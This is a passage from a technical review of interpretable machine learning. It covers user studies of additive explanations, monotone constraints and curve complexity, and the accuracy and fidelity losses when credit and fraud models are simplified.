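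More importantly, none of the questions was about how two features work together, for instance whether the evening peak also occurs at weekends. Unlike the rule about 5 o'clock on working days, additive curves can't show this.

Additive explanations leave out much more on some datasets than on others. The table compares full-sized explanations. For bikes and loan scores, the numbers are errors, so lower is better. For pneumonia and credit, they are AUC, so higher is better. AUC is the percentage of pairs, each with one case that had the outcome and one that didn't, in which the model gives the higher score to the case that had it.

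| Data | Network | Curves | Curves plus pairs of features | Tree | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike demand | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| Loan scores | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.66 | 3.45 |
| Pneumonia | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 82.1 |
| Credit | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 | 79.2 |

On the pneumonia and credit data, the curves predicted as well as the network, and adding interactions didn't improve the predictions. On the bike data, adding them reduced the error by over a third. The user study used the bike data, so its additive curves described the network rather poorly, and its questions didn't reveal this weakness.

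Adding interactions to the display makes it harder to read. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, only a few participants could correctly read a heatmap of two interacting features. Participants wanted to choose which pairs of features to look at, and *EUCA* suggests that software should point out the pairs with the strongest interactions.

### Additive judgement from several cues

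An additive explanation leaves the reader to combine the contributions. Psychologists have studied whether people naturally combine information by adding, usually in tasks where they learn from examples. Juslin (2015), in *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, suggests that people may add because limited working memory leads them to consider one cue at a time and adjust a running estimate. If the size of each adjustment doesn't depend on the other cues, the final estimate is a sum.

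Karlsson, Juslin and Olsson (2008), in *Exemplar-based inference in multi-attribute decision making*, review experiments in which Swedish students judged the toxicity of invented "death bugs". Each bug had four features, such as long legs, that were either present (1) or absent (0). In one version of the task the features' effects added up:

toxicity = 50 + 4C₁ + 3C₂ + 2C₃ + C₄.

In another version they multiplied:

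toxicity = 51 + 0.0009875 × e^(4C₁ + 3C₂ + 2C₃ + C₄).

Students saw 11 of the 16 possible bugs 20 times each and were told the right answer each time. Then they judged all 16 without feedback. Their judgments of the five new bugs show whether they had learned a weight for each feature or remembered individual bugs. Students who learned weights can add them up for a new bug. Those who remember individual bugs can only average the toxicity of similar ones, so their estimates can't go beyond the range they saw in training. In the multiplicative task, the bug with all four features has a toxicity of 72.75, but no training bug exceeds 59.

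The researchers fitted both accounts to the students' judgements:

| Task | Variance explained by adding weights | Variance explained by remembered bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 95% | 89% |
| Multiplicative | 46% | 92% |

Students judged familiar bugs about equally well in both tasks, but they judged new bugs much worse in the multiplicative task, where they had learned the answers for the familiar bugs but not the rule. *Building Memory Representations for Exemplar-Based Judgment* notes that researchers have repeatedly found that people turn to remembered examples in this way when a linear rule fails.

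Another experiment varied the order of the training bugs. When each bug differed from the previous one in a single feature, students learned the additive task faster and the multiplicative task more slowly than when several features changed at once. Comparing two bugs that differ in one feature reveals that feature's weight if effects add up, but if they multiply, the apparent weight changes from one pair to the next.

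When adding failed, people didn't always succeed by using memory instead. In another task, bugs with a middling total were more toxic than those with a high or low total. People's judgements were very poor, and neither adding nor memory explained them well. Even when the answers contained no random error and the most informative bugs appeared especially often, only 60 percent of participants gave judgements that were significantly correlated with the right answers for bugs they had already seen. Karlsson and colleagues suspect that people kept looking for an additive rule and so never memorised the examples.

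The evidence that people tend strongly towards simple sums is mixed. In *Information integration in multiple-cue judgments*, Slovic and Brehmer tested whether the strain of combining several cues leads people to treat curved relationships as straight lines. Three experiments did not support this hypothesis. However, it concerned the shape of each cue's effect, and people could treat the individual effects as curved and still add them up.

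A good fit also doesn't prove that people added up the cues. According to *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, researchers often interpret such fits as a sign of informal judgement, in which people roughly estimate each cue's effect without using a formula.

The students had to discover a rule, whereas an explanation can state it. Still, their habits suggest that a loan applicant given a list of reasons and numbers will probably treat each reason separately and add them up, whether or not the bank's model does. This makes an additive model easy to explain, but it also makes a wrong additive explanation easy to believe if the model has interactions.

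Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) found that people combining several risks relied on additive shortcuts, which were surprisingly accurate. They consistently combined the risks correctly only when the problem was framed additively.

### Weights in log-odds and in percentage points

The multiplicative bug rule becomes additive again if one subtracts 51 and takes the logarithm. This didn't help the students, who saw only the toxicity. Readers of a logistic regression have a similar problem, because its weights add up in log-odds but its output is a probability.

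Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, illustrate the difficulty of interpreting a logistic model's weights with two people, Alice and Bob, whose predicted risks are 10 and 25 percent. Both learn that raising a feature by one unit adds 1.61 to the score, which makes the odds about five times as high. With that increase, Alice's risk rises to 36 percent and Bob's to 62.5 percent. If the threshold for high risk is 50 percent, only Bob would be above it, and neither of them could have known this from the number 1.61.

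Their remedy, the Linearised Additive Model, replaces the S-shaped curve that turns scores into probabilities with a straight line:

risk = ½ + score / 5.2, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The constant 5.2 (more exactly 5.1994) minimizes the squared error of the straight-line approximation. It is the same for every model, so no model needs retraining. One unit of log-odds then corresponds to 19 percentage points, and a weight of 1.61 corresponds to 31.

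| | Alice before | Alice after | Bob before | Bob after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic model | 10% | 36% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Linearised model | 8% | 39% | 29% | 60% |

To test whether this helps, Dervovic and colleagues sent a survey to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan, and analysed the answers of 36. Each question showed the weights of a two-feature logistic model and of its linearised version, with an input and both outputs. One feature then changed by a stated amount. Participants said whether each output would rise or fall, and picked the size of the change from four values or answered "don't know". They saw three worked examples, then answered six test questions.

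The two versions differed little on questions about the direction of the change. The share of correct answers was 3 to 16 percentage points higher with the linearised model (95 percent confidence interval), which is unsurprising because the sign of a weight gives the direction in both versions. The advantage was 23 to 50 points on questions about the size of the change. On these questions, most answers were right with the linearised model, while the most common answer with the logistic model was "don't know", followed by wrong answers.

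The participants didn't know what kind of model they were looking at. Anyone who assumed that multiplying a weight by a change in input gives the change in output was right about the linearised model but wrong about the logistic one. The study therefore shows how people read bare weights, which is useful to know if a bank plans to publish them, but not how well the same experts would do if they were told that the model was logistic and given the formula. Participants weren't very aware of the difference between the models. More of them said that neither model was easy to use than chose the linearised one, and only one participant chose the logistic model.

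Accuracy fell only slightly by most measures. On eight public datasets about credit and bankruptcy, linearising three types of additive model lowered the AUC (here on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.003 or less. AUC is an undemanding test, however, because it depends only on how applicants are ranked, and a straight line preserves the ranking except among those whose predicted risk reaches 0 or 100 percent. Calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual frequencies, got worse by about 0.005 on average and 0.03 in the worst range of predictions.

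The cut-offs at 0 and 100 percent are the main weakness. Any logistic risk below about 7 percent becomes 0, and any above 93 percent becomes 100. On data from the lender Lending Club, two of the linearised models gave about 80 percent of cases a risk of exactly 0 or 100 percent. Additivity also fails at the cut-offs. An applicant with a logistic risk of 3 percent starts at 0 in the linearised model, and the extra 1.61 raises her risk by 14 points, less than half the increase for Alice and Bob. Dervovic and colleagues suggest using a flatter line if such cases matter, although this makes the approximation worse elsewhere.

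### Attributions as a guide to the better model

People may also use explanations to judge whether a model is good. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested whether feature attributions help with this, using 796 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each of ten rounds, participants saw two models' predictions for the price of an Airbnb listing, with a bar chart of the features that were important to each model. They then predicted which model would be more accurate on new listings.

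One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right answer. Each participant saw bars from one of four sources:

- *Ridge regression*, a linear model whose training shrinks all the weights.
- *Lasso regression*, a linear model whose training sets some weights to exactly zero.
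- *SHAP*, a method that computes Shapley values, here for a more complex model.
- *Random numbers*, as a placebo.

The data came in two versions, one with 19 numeric features and one with eight more, mostly categories coded as yes/no columns in which most entries are zero. The paper calls the larger version sparse. The table gives the share of correct answers and, in brackets, how much higher the New York model's accuracy score actually was.

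| Source of the bars | 19 numeric features | With eight more features | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge | 55.1% (0.01) | 46.7% (0.14) | 50.9% |
| Lasso | 54.1% (0.01) | 54.3% (0.15) | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% (0.20) | 69.5% (0.36) | 61.6% |

Dinu and colleagues conclude that ridge regression, the simplest method, did best after a statistical model adjusted for differences between people and between listings. This matches the results for the numeric data, but in the raw totals ridge came last and SHAP came first. With the additional features, the order reversed in the statistical model too, so the experiment doesn't support the simplest explanation in general.

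Even ridge's lead on the numeric data means little, because the two models its readers compared were almost equally accurate, whereas those compared by SHAP's readers differed in accuracy by 0.20. The size of the difference can't fully explain the results, since SHAP's readers still did little better than chance on the numeric data, and ridge's readers did worse than chance when the difference was 0.14.

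The placebo results suggest that participants may often have ignored the bars and chosen the model with the smaller error on the listing, which the screen also showed. Choosing that way would have given the right answer for five of the ten numeric examples and six of the ten others, and people with random bars got 49.5 and 60.2 percent right. The instructions had warned participants that a smaller error on one listing doesn't always indicate the better model.

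The number of features shown, from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect when people chose between two models. To choose, they need a sense of what should affect the price of a room, and a shorter list of features doesn't give them that. In the apartment experiments, however, a visible formula with two features was easier to simulate than one with eight.

### Rated ease and better decisions

In a study of loan decisions, the explanation people liked best was not the one that helped them most. Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, asked 179 people to decide on four loan applications using a model's predictions, two of which were wrong. Participants decided before and after seeing an explanation, which was a list of feature contributions, an if-then rule, or a counterfactual.

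People rated the rules the easiest to understand and the most satisfying, and the counterfactuals the least satisfying, with the feature contributions in between. But only the counterfactuals significantly improved decisions, by 0.31 correct answers out of four. Most of this gain came from people who had read that the model was only 63 percent accurate. The researchers also tested each type of explanation separately and did not compare the gains directly. A bank that chose its explanations by asking applicants or loan officers which was simplest would have picked the rules, which did not significantly improve decisions.

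## User studies of monotone relationships and curve shape

People might prefer a monotone model because it is easier to understand, or because it agrees with what they already believe. Most of the direct evidence is about the second reason, since researchers have usually asked experts whether they would accept such a model, not whether they can use it.

### Rules that run in the expected direction

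In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) used a program to learn rules for detecting early dementia from patients' age, sex, education and answers to two standard screening tests. Some of the rules made little sense to neurologists. One classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street.

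The researchers then specified the direction in which each feature should count and stopped the program from using conditions that went the other way. These constraints didn't reduce accuracy. Over 50 trials, the rules were right 90.7 percent of the time with the constraints and 90.6 percent without them. Reversing all the constraints lowered the figure to 88.1 percent. The average list of rules had 4.65 conditions without constraints, including 2.13 that went the wrong way, and 4.30 conditions with constraints.

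Two neurologists each read 32 lists, 16 of each kind, printed on separate sheets in random order. They rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients.

| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, no constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating, with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Correlation of rating with wrong-way conditions | 0.43 | 0.62 |
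| Correlation of rating with number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Correlation of rating with number of rules | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The paper reports the correlations without signs, but the averages imply that more wrong-way conditions went with lower ratings. The direction of the conditions mattered more to both neurologists than the length of the list, though all the lists were fairly short. The first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim. The second had no connection with it and rated even the constrained lists only 2.38 out of 10 on average, so the constraints made the rules less objectionable to this neurologist but still not acceptable.

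The list containing the rule about the date and the street is already monotone, although the study is usually described as a test of monotonicity. The list classifies patients as normal if they satisfy any of three rules, and each of its six features always counts in the same direction. Not knowing the date, for example, can only move a patient towards "normal". The list is objectionable because four of the six features count in the direction that contradicts medical knowledge, but its shape is no more complicated than that of a constrained list. Pazzani and colleagues also didn't test whether the neurologists could apply the constrained rules faster or with fewer mistakes.

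A follow-up by the same researchers, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

### Clinicians choosing between two models

Few recent studies seem to test monotone models directly on people. One example is *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a prostate cancer study by Vallon, Overman and colleagues. After surveying five clinicians, they identified nine features, including age and tumour stage, for which a higher value should never raise a patient's predicted chance of surviving ten years. A model made of many decision trees, trained on 68,345 patients, broke this expectation for several features. A constrained version was just as accurate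 (both had an AUC of 0.77).

Six clinicians then compared constrained and unconstrained models for 36 patients each. For every patient, they saw two bar charts of Shapley values, each showing one model's five most important features, and chose the better prediction. They didn't know how the models differed. The researchers had trained these models on only 400 patients, a size at which the two kinds were about equally accurate but behaved differently.

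The further apart the two models' attributions were, the more likely clinicians were to choose the constrained model. Each additional unit of distance multiplied the odds by about 1.34 (p = 0.031). This trend doesn't establish that clinicians preferred the constrained model overall. Clinicians also couldn't tell from the charts whether an effect was monotone, because each chart covered only one patient. They could judge whether a contribution looked plausible for that patient, which is again a test of belief.

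Acceptance of a model can even fall as people understand it better. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared five tools for visualizing explanations of biased models. People who understood the models better trusted them less, largely because they noticed the bias. A rise in experts' willingness to use a model is therefore poor evidence that they understand it.

### Learning rising, falling and peaked relationships

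Function-learning experiments come closer to measuring ease. Participants see one quantity, predict another, and are then shown the right answer. After many rounds, experimenters can compare how quickly people learned different relationships.

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, had 108 students predict how strongly various amounts of an unknown substance would arouse people. The relationship was a straight line for a third of the students, a curve that rose ever more slowly for another third, and a curve that rose to a peak and then fell for the rest. Each student had 200 rounds with feedback. At first, errors were smallest for the line and largest for the peaked curve. By the end, the difference had nearly disappeared, with an average error of 2.4 on a 250-point scale.

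The students had practised only with amounts between 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers then tested them on the rest of the scale. All 72 students who had learned a rising relationship continued it in the right direction. Of the 36 who had learned the peaked one, 29 predicted a fall on both sides, five only on the low side, and two on neither. People can therefore learn a peaked relationship well, but they take longer, and some learn only the part they have seen.

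Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, in *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, reviewed many experiments of this kind. They arrived at a tentative order from easiest to hardest:

- rising straight lines
- other rising curves
- falling relationships
- relationships that change direction
- cyclic relationships, which rise and fall repeatedly

Only one experiment supports the last place in the ranking. Errors can differ greatly between curve shapes. In a 1963 study by Carroll, the average error during training was 0.03 for a straight line and 0.58 for a quadratic curve that changed direction. When Carroll paired the same inputs and answers erratically, the errors were 0.94 and 1.29, respectively. The error was thus 97 percent lower with the straight line than with its erratic pairing, and 55 percent lower with the quadratic curve.

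This order supports the view that monotone relationships are easier, but people's expectations could explain part of it. People learn a rising line much faster than a falling one, though the two are equally simple. They seem to start by assuming that more of one thing goes with more of the other. *Memory, perceptual, and motor costs affect the strength of categorical encoding* cites estimates that people initially consider a rising line about ten times as probable as a falling one, and a hundred to a thousand times as probable as a non-linear relationship.

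Busemeyer and colleagues simulated the experiments with a small neural network, which helps to separate the two explanations. Without any built-in expectations, the network had a larger error on Carroll's quadratic curve (0.13) than on his line (0.03). But it learned rising lines faster than falling ones, as people do, only after the researchers built in an expectation that the two quantities rise together. If people learn at all like this network, curves that change direction are harder to learn partly because of their shape, while falling lines are harder only because people don't expect them.

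Whether a relationship is straight may also matter less than whether it is monotone. *Memory, perceptual, and motor costs* tested how people learn the weights of objects. People treated the objects as one family just as strongly when weight rose with size along an S-shaped curve as when it rose in a straight line. In an earlier study by the same group, people didn't learn such a family when the relationship was non-monotone.

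People learn the relationship between two quantities fastest when the quantities' names suggest the true relationship and slowest when they suggest a different one, as when price and quality turn out to be negatively related. People adjust with practice, but Byun found in *Interaction between prior knowledge and type of nonlinear relationship on function learning* that they tended to fall back on their earlier beliefs when predicting beyond the range they had practised, even if they had learned the relationship very well. A loan officer who has learned from experience that a model's risk score dips in the middle of a feature's range might likewise assume the usual direction for an unusually high value.

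Readers of a plotted curve can see where it turns, so they don't have to discover the relationship from hundreds of examples. The learning experiments are more relevant to people who see only a model's outputs, or who have to remember a curve they can no longer see.

### Visual chunks and reading time

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, measured the effort of reading and memorizing curves by counting visual chunks, the stretches of a curve between turning points (peaks and troughs). A curve with three turning points has four chunks. Their method, also called COGAM, simplifies a generalized additive model by smoothing some curves, replacing others with straight lines and dropping the least useful features. It displays each straight line as a single bar whose length gives the feature's weight.

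The researchers showed 305 people an explanation of house prices and asked them to memorize it. Each person saw one of 27 versions, which had 4, 8 or 12 features. The researchers then estimated how much each element of the explanation added to the logarithm of the reading time.

| Element | Added to log reading time |
|---|---|
| One chunk of a curve | 0.039 |
| A straight line in its own graph | 0.071 |
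| A straight line shown as a bar | 0.048 |

A typical curve had about 3.4 chunks, so it added 0.13, nearly twice as much as a straight line in its own graph. The paper converts these figures into weights, with one chunk of a curve as the unit. A straight-line graph gets a weight of 1.83, which matches the table. A bar gets 0.686, but dividing the figure for a bar (0.048) by the figure for a chunk (0.039) gives 1.23. The published weight is close to the ratio of a bar to a straight-line graph, so the researchers may have divided by the wrong number.

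The calibration also doesn't establish that extra turns slow readers down. The number of chunks per curve hardly varied, so the experiment mainly compared explanations with different numbers of curves. When the researchers estimated the effects of curves and chunks separately, each extra curve added 0.385 and each extra chunk subtracted 0.073. The two effects are hard to tell apart with so little variation, so the negative estimate for chunks may not mean that extra turns make a curve quicker to read.

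COGAM's software fits many versions of a model, and a developer can choose among them by accuracy and estimated reading effort. On two of four datasets, some versions were about as accurate as a full set of curves and required about as little effort as a sparse linear model. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, some versions required less effort than the linear model at similar accuracy, because a few curves replaced many bars.

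Abdul and colleagues then tested three explanations of house prices on people who had passed a chart-reading test. Only about a fifth of those who started the survey passed. The paper reports 398 participants, but its groups add up to 381: 130 saw a sparse linear model, 131 saw a COGAM and 120 saw a full set of curves. The researchers had chosen a COGAM that combined accuracy and low effort particularly well.

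People read the linear model and the COGAM faster than the full curves and remembered them better. But when they had the explanation in front of them and estimated how the price would change if one feature changed, they made the smallest errors with the full curves, larger ones with the COGAM and the largest with the linear model. Some participants said that the bars required too much arithmetic and that negative weights were confusing. The paper is inconsistent about which explanation people rated as easiest. In its statistical test, the linear model and the COGAM were rated easier than the full curves, but its summary describes the linear model as the hardest to understand.

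The result for calculating a change conflicts with the bicycle study by Tan and colleagues, in which the linear formula did better than the curves. Tan and colleagues counted correct answers, whereas Abdul and colleagues measured how far off people were. An estimate read from a curve is usually close, but a slip in multiplication can make an answer badly wrong.

### Turning points and perceived effort

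In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) compared the mental effort of reading different curves. They fitted three types of generalized additive model to 20 real datasets, selected 144 of the 1,120 resulting shape functions, and plotted them with standardized axes and no labels. They recruited 83 people online, and the 57 who answered all five questions of a test on reading line graphs took part. After practising on some plots, participants rated the mental effort of reading individual curves on a scale from 1 to 9, ranked curves by effort, and chose the harder of two curves.

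The researchers compared five measures that a program can compute from a curve: the number of turning points, the number of visual chunks, the curve's length, the lowest degree of a polynomial that fits it well, and the average spacing between turning points. The first two columns below show what share of the variance in the curves' average ratings each measure explained, before and after taking the measure's logarithm. The third column shows the measure's average correlation with people's rankings, and the fourth shows the share of paired choices it predicted.

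| Measure | Variance explained | After taking logs | Correlation with rankings | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning points | 73.2% | 86.4% | 0.76 | 75.4% |
| Visual chunks | 69.1% | 85.7% | 0.68 | 70.6% |
| Length | 61.2% | 69.4% | 0.69 | 78.3% |
| Polynomial degree | 57.5% | 73.5% | 0.72 | 73.9% |
| Spacing of turns | 48.4% | 69.5% | 0.61 | 71.3% |
| Average human rating | – | – | 0.76 | 80.3% |

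The number of turning points did best on the ratings and the rankings, but it beat visual chunks on the ratings by only 0.7 percentage points. Length correctly predicted the most choices, mainly because two curves almost never have exactly the same length. In 9 percent of the pairs, both curves had the same number of turning points, so that measure made no prediction. When it did make one, it was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for length.

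In COGAM, the number of chunks is the number of turning points plus one. If Kruschel and colleagues had counted chunks this way, both measures would have explained exactly the same variance before taking logs. The variance explained differed, so their program must have counted chunks differently, perhaps by ignoring small wiggles. Two papers that report visual chunks may therefore be reporting different quantities.

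The fitted model is

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + turning points).

A curve without turning points gets a predicted rating of 1.7, one with four gets 3.9, and one with fifty gets 7.1. The first turn adds 0.95 points, while the twelfth adds only 0.11. After a dozen turns, readers have presumably stopped following each one and just see the curve as jagged.

The 86.4 percent figure is for ratings averaged over at least 12 people. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between individuals, so the formula would predict one person's rating less well. The researchers also used the same 144 curves to choose the logarithm, fit the formula and calculate the percentage.

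### A staircase, a straight line and a peak

Turning points measure departures from monotonicity, so they can't distinguish one monotone curve from another. Three curves in a unit square serve as examples. The first is a straight line from the bottom left corner to the top right. The second is a staircase between the same corners, with ten flat steps of equal width and nine equal jumps. The third rises in a straight line to the middle of the top edge and falls back to the bottom.

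| Measure | Straight line | Staircase | One peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning points | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted effort | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Visual chunks, unweighted | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Visual chunks, with COGAM's weights | 1.83 | 1 | 2 |
| Length | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| Main-effect complexity | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Jumps | 0 | 9 | 0 |

By the number of turning points, the staircase is as simple as the line. Counting chunks doesn't separate them either, since it only adds one to each number. COGAM's weights are worse because they make the staircase simpler than the line. A straight line in its own graph counts as 1.83, and a non-linear curve without turns counts as 1. The main-effect complexity of Molnar and colleagues is the same for both shapes, because a single straight line accounts for 99 percent of this staircase's variance and the measure requires only 95 percent.

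Length does distinguish the staircase from the line, but it doesn't show how many steps a staircase has. The staircase covers a horizontal distance of 1 and a vertical distance of 1, so its length is 2. A staircase with a hundred steps has the same length, because its steps and jumps also add up to 1 in each direction. No curve that only rises can be longer than 2 in this plot, so any longer curve must turn somewhere. Counting the jumps would measure the number of steps in a monotone curve, and the count would be easy to report alongside the number of turning points.

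Whether the steps matter depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose the curve shows how the share of credit used affects predicted risk. The line and the staircase both show an applicant that using more credit never helps. If she wants to know what she would gain by cutting her credit use by two percentage points, the line gives the same small improvement wherever she starts. With the staircase, the cut changes nothing about four times out of five and otherwise moves her down by a ninth of the curve's full height, so she has to know where the nearest jump is.

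### Perceived effort and correct use

Kruschel and colleagues collected ratings of how hard a curve seems to read, which may not reflect how well people use it. In the COGAM experiment, ratings of mental effort didn't differ significantly between the three explanations, although reading time, memory and accuracy all did. However, Kruschel and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which curves with higher predicted effort led more participants to misread values. Reading values correctly matters, but it is only part of understanding what a model does with a feature.

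Participants also saw one curve at a time, so the formula doesn't cover the effort of combining several. Adding up the predicted ratings for each curve wouldn't show whether a model with ten straight lines takes more effort overall than a model with two curves that each turn twice.

Kruschel and colleagues suggest that developers could use the formula while building a model, to reduce reading effort without losing performance. However, simplifying a curve may remove a turn that reflects a real pattern in the data. In the bicycle study, an accurate curve for hour of day needs at least three turning points, for the two commuting peaks and the trough between them. A curve with three turning points has a predicted effort of 3.6, compared with 1.7 for a straight line, but the straight line hid the rush hours from readers.

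People who saw the bicycle curve knew that it showed rentals over a day, but those who rated unlabelled curves had no such context. The learning experiments suggest that this matters, because people learn a relationship faster when its labels lead them to expect it. Two peaks at commuting times may be easier to remember than the same two peaks on an unlabelled axis.

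## Measured losses when a model is simplified

Simplifying a model can reduce its accuracy, its fidelity to the original, or both. Suppose a bank's model correctly predicts whether 80 of 100 borrowers will repay, and a simpler rule disagrees with it about 10 of them. The rule's fidelity, the share of borrowers for whom it matches the model's prediction, is 90 percent. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 70 percent, if the model was right about all 10, to 90 percent, if the model was wrong about all 10.

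If the bank replaces the model with the rule, only the rule's accuracy matters, but if it keeps the model and offers the rule as an explanation, the rule's fidelity to the model matters too. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin argues that 90 percent fidelity isn't enough for an explanation, because a tenth of the explanations would be wrong and people couldn't trust any of them without knowing which.

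### One equation in five forms

Lumadjeng and colleagues measured both losses on the same models. They start with an equation that multiplies features, each raised to a fitted power, as in their three-feature example:

score = c × (credit use)^1.4 × (months employed)^−0.9 × (age)^−0.4.

They then derive four simpler forms:

- *Pruning* keeps only the features with the largest powers, ignoring signs. The researchers kept as few features as they could while staying within 0.01 of the full equation's accuracy score on a separate set of cases.
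- *Directions only* replaces each remaining power with 1 or −1.
- *The scorecard* turns each feature into a yes/no condition, such as credit use above the median, and gives each condition one to five points.
- *The tally* uses the same conditions but counts each as one.

All the features are on a scale from 0.01 to 10.01, which limits how much pruning can change the score. Dropping age from the example changes the logarithm of the score by at most 4.6 × 0.4, or 1.84, so the score changes by at most a factor of 6.3. Dropping the smallest powers minimizes this worst-case change, but accuracy can still fall.

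Using directions only can change which applicant looks riskier. Suppose one applicant has scaled values of 8 for credit use, 4 for months employed and 4 for age, and another has 4, 2 and 3. Without the constant c, the full equation gives them 3.0 and 2.4, so the first looks riskier. With directions only, the scores are 8 / (4 × 4) = 0.50 and 4 / (2 × 3) = 0.67, so the second looks riskier.

The scorecard gives five points to the feature with the largest power and scales the others to match, so employment gets 5 × 0.9 / 1.4, which rounds to 3. The applicant described earlier, with high credit use and short employment, gets 8 points. If his scaled credit use falls from 8 to 4 but stays above the median, he still gets 8 points, although the equation's score drops by 62 percent.

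### Losses on four financial datasets

The researchers tested the five forms on loan defaults, credit-card defaults and two kinds of fraud. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are defaults or frauds, and recall is the share of all defaults or frauds that the model flags. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of defaults or frauds in the data.

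Fidelity here means rank agreement (Kendall's tau), which is 1 if a form puts every pair of cases in the same order as the full equation and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table gives the accuracy score, with rank agreement in brackets. All figures are averages over five random splits of the data.

| Data and share of positive cases | Full equation | Pruned | Directions only | Scorecard | Tally |
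|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, 10.1% | 0.886 | 0.885 (0.85) | 0.642 (0.57) | 0.329 (0.21) | 0.300 (0.20) |
| Credit-card default, 22.1% | 0.380 | 0.377 (0.82) | 0.381 (0.74) | 0.303 (0.38) | 0.334 (0.53) |
| Account fraud, 9.4% | 0.647 | 0.647 (0.85) | 0.639 (0.83) | 0.333 (0.67) | 0.291 (0.66) |
| Card fraud, 0.17% | 0.677 | 0.675 (0.70) | 0.621 (0.61) | 0.018 (0.26) | 0.017 (0.41) |

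Pruning barely reduced accuracy, even though it cut the loan equation from 42 features to six or seven and the card-fraud equation from 30 to three. Turning measurements into yes/no conditions reduced accuracy far more. Using only directions reduced accuracy a lot on the loan data, but little or not at all on the credit-card default and account-fraud data.

On the credit-card default data, the directions-only form was as accurate as the full equation, although the two ranked only about 87 percent of borrower pairs in the same order. Many disagreements don't affect accuracy. Swapping two borrowers who both repay, for example, lowers the agreement but leaves the precision-recall score unchanged. With a default rate of 22 percent, about two thirds of pairs have the same outcome. A bank could replace the equation with this form without losing accuracy, but if it kept the equation and used the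 form to explain it, the form would often be wrong about which of two borrowers the equation ranks as riskier.

Retaining more information didn't always help. On the credit-card default data, the tally, which ignores the powers, was more accurate than the scorecard and closer to the equation.

Simplification can also give a trivial feature a decisive role. In one fitted equation for account fraud, an indicator of the account holder's sex is raised to the power of 0.01, so changing it alters the score by about 7 percent. The tally made from this equation flags an account only when all four conditions hold. One condition is that this indicator equals 1, so the tally never flags an account held by someone of the other sex.

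Lumadjeng and colleagues also converted each form's scores into probabilities and found that the probabilities matched the actual frequencies well. This is a weak test, because a model that gives every case the average risk also passes it. The card-fraud scorecard had a calibration error of 0.000, although it ranked cases only slightly better than chance.

Most of the seven features in the simplified loan model, such as total interest received and the size of the last payment, describe repayments, so a bank could use the model to monitor existing loans but not to decide on applications. The researchers set every cut-off at the median instead of searching for the best one, so the low scorecard results reflect the loss from this particular conversion. A scorecard fitted directly to the data might do much better.

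### Predicting rank agreement in advance

Lumadjeng and colleagues derived a formula that predicts how closely the directions-only form will agree with the full equation before anyone tests it. Taking logarithms turns both forms into weighted sums of the logarithms of the features. If β lists the fitted powers, d lists their signs (with 0 for dropped features), and Σ is the covariance matrix of the log features, the correlation between the two sums is

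ρ = βᵀΣd / √(βᵀΣβ × dᵀΣd),

and the predicted rank agreement is

τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ.

In the three-feature example, suppose the log features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Then ρ = (1.4 + 0.9 + 0.4) / √(2.93 × 3) = 0.91, and τ is 0.73. If all three powers had the same size, both would be 1. Under these assumptions, ignoring the sizes of the powers reduces agreement more when those sizes are more unequal.

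The prediction was accurate for the loan, credit-card default and card-fraud data, with an average error of 0.017 and a maximum of 0.039 across 15 fitted models. It failed on the account-fraud data, where the average error was 0.236. In three of the five fits on that data, the formula predicted an agreement of about 0.82, but the researchers observed about 0.98. In another, it predicted 0.85, but they observed 0.44.

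The first equation for ρ holds for any data, but the conversion to τ assumes the log features have a bell-shaped or similar distribution. The main features in the account-fraud data are small whole numbers, such as how many accounts share a device, so many cases have tied scores. These ties affect rank agreement but hardly affect the correlation.

Even with a correct prediction of rank agreement, the bank can't tell how much accuracy it will lose. Rank agreement was similar on the card-fraud and loan data (0.61 and 0.57), but going from the pruned equation to directions alone lowered accuracy by 0.054 on the card-fraud data and by 0.243 on the loan data.

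### Readers' preferences among the forms

In the survey described earlier, respondents saw the pruned equation and the three simpler forms for the loan and account-fraud data, without accuracy figures. They rated the simpler forms as easier but understood all four about equally well. However, the comprehension questions covered only how a stated condition affects the prediction, which is much easier to work out than whether the model would flag a case.

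| Form preferred for practical use | Finance and risk, 14 people | AI researchers, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Directions only | 57% | 18% |
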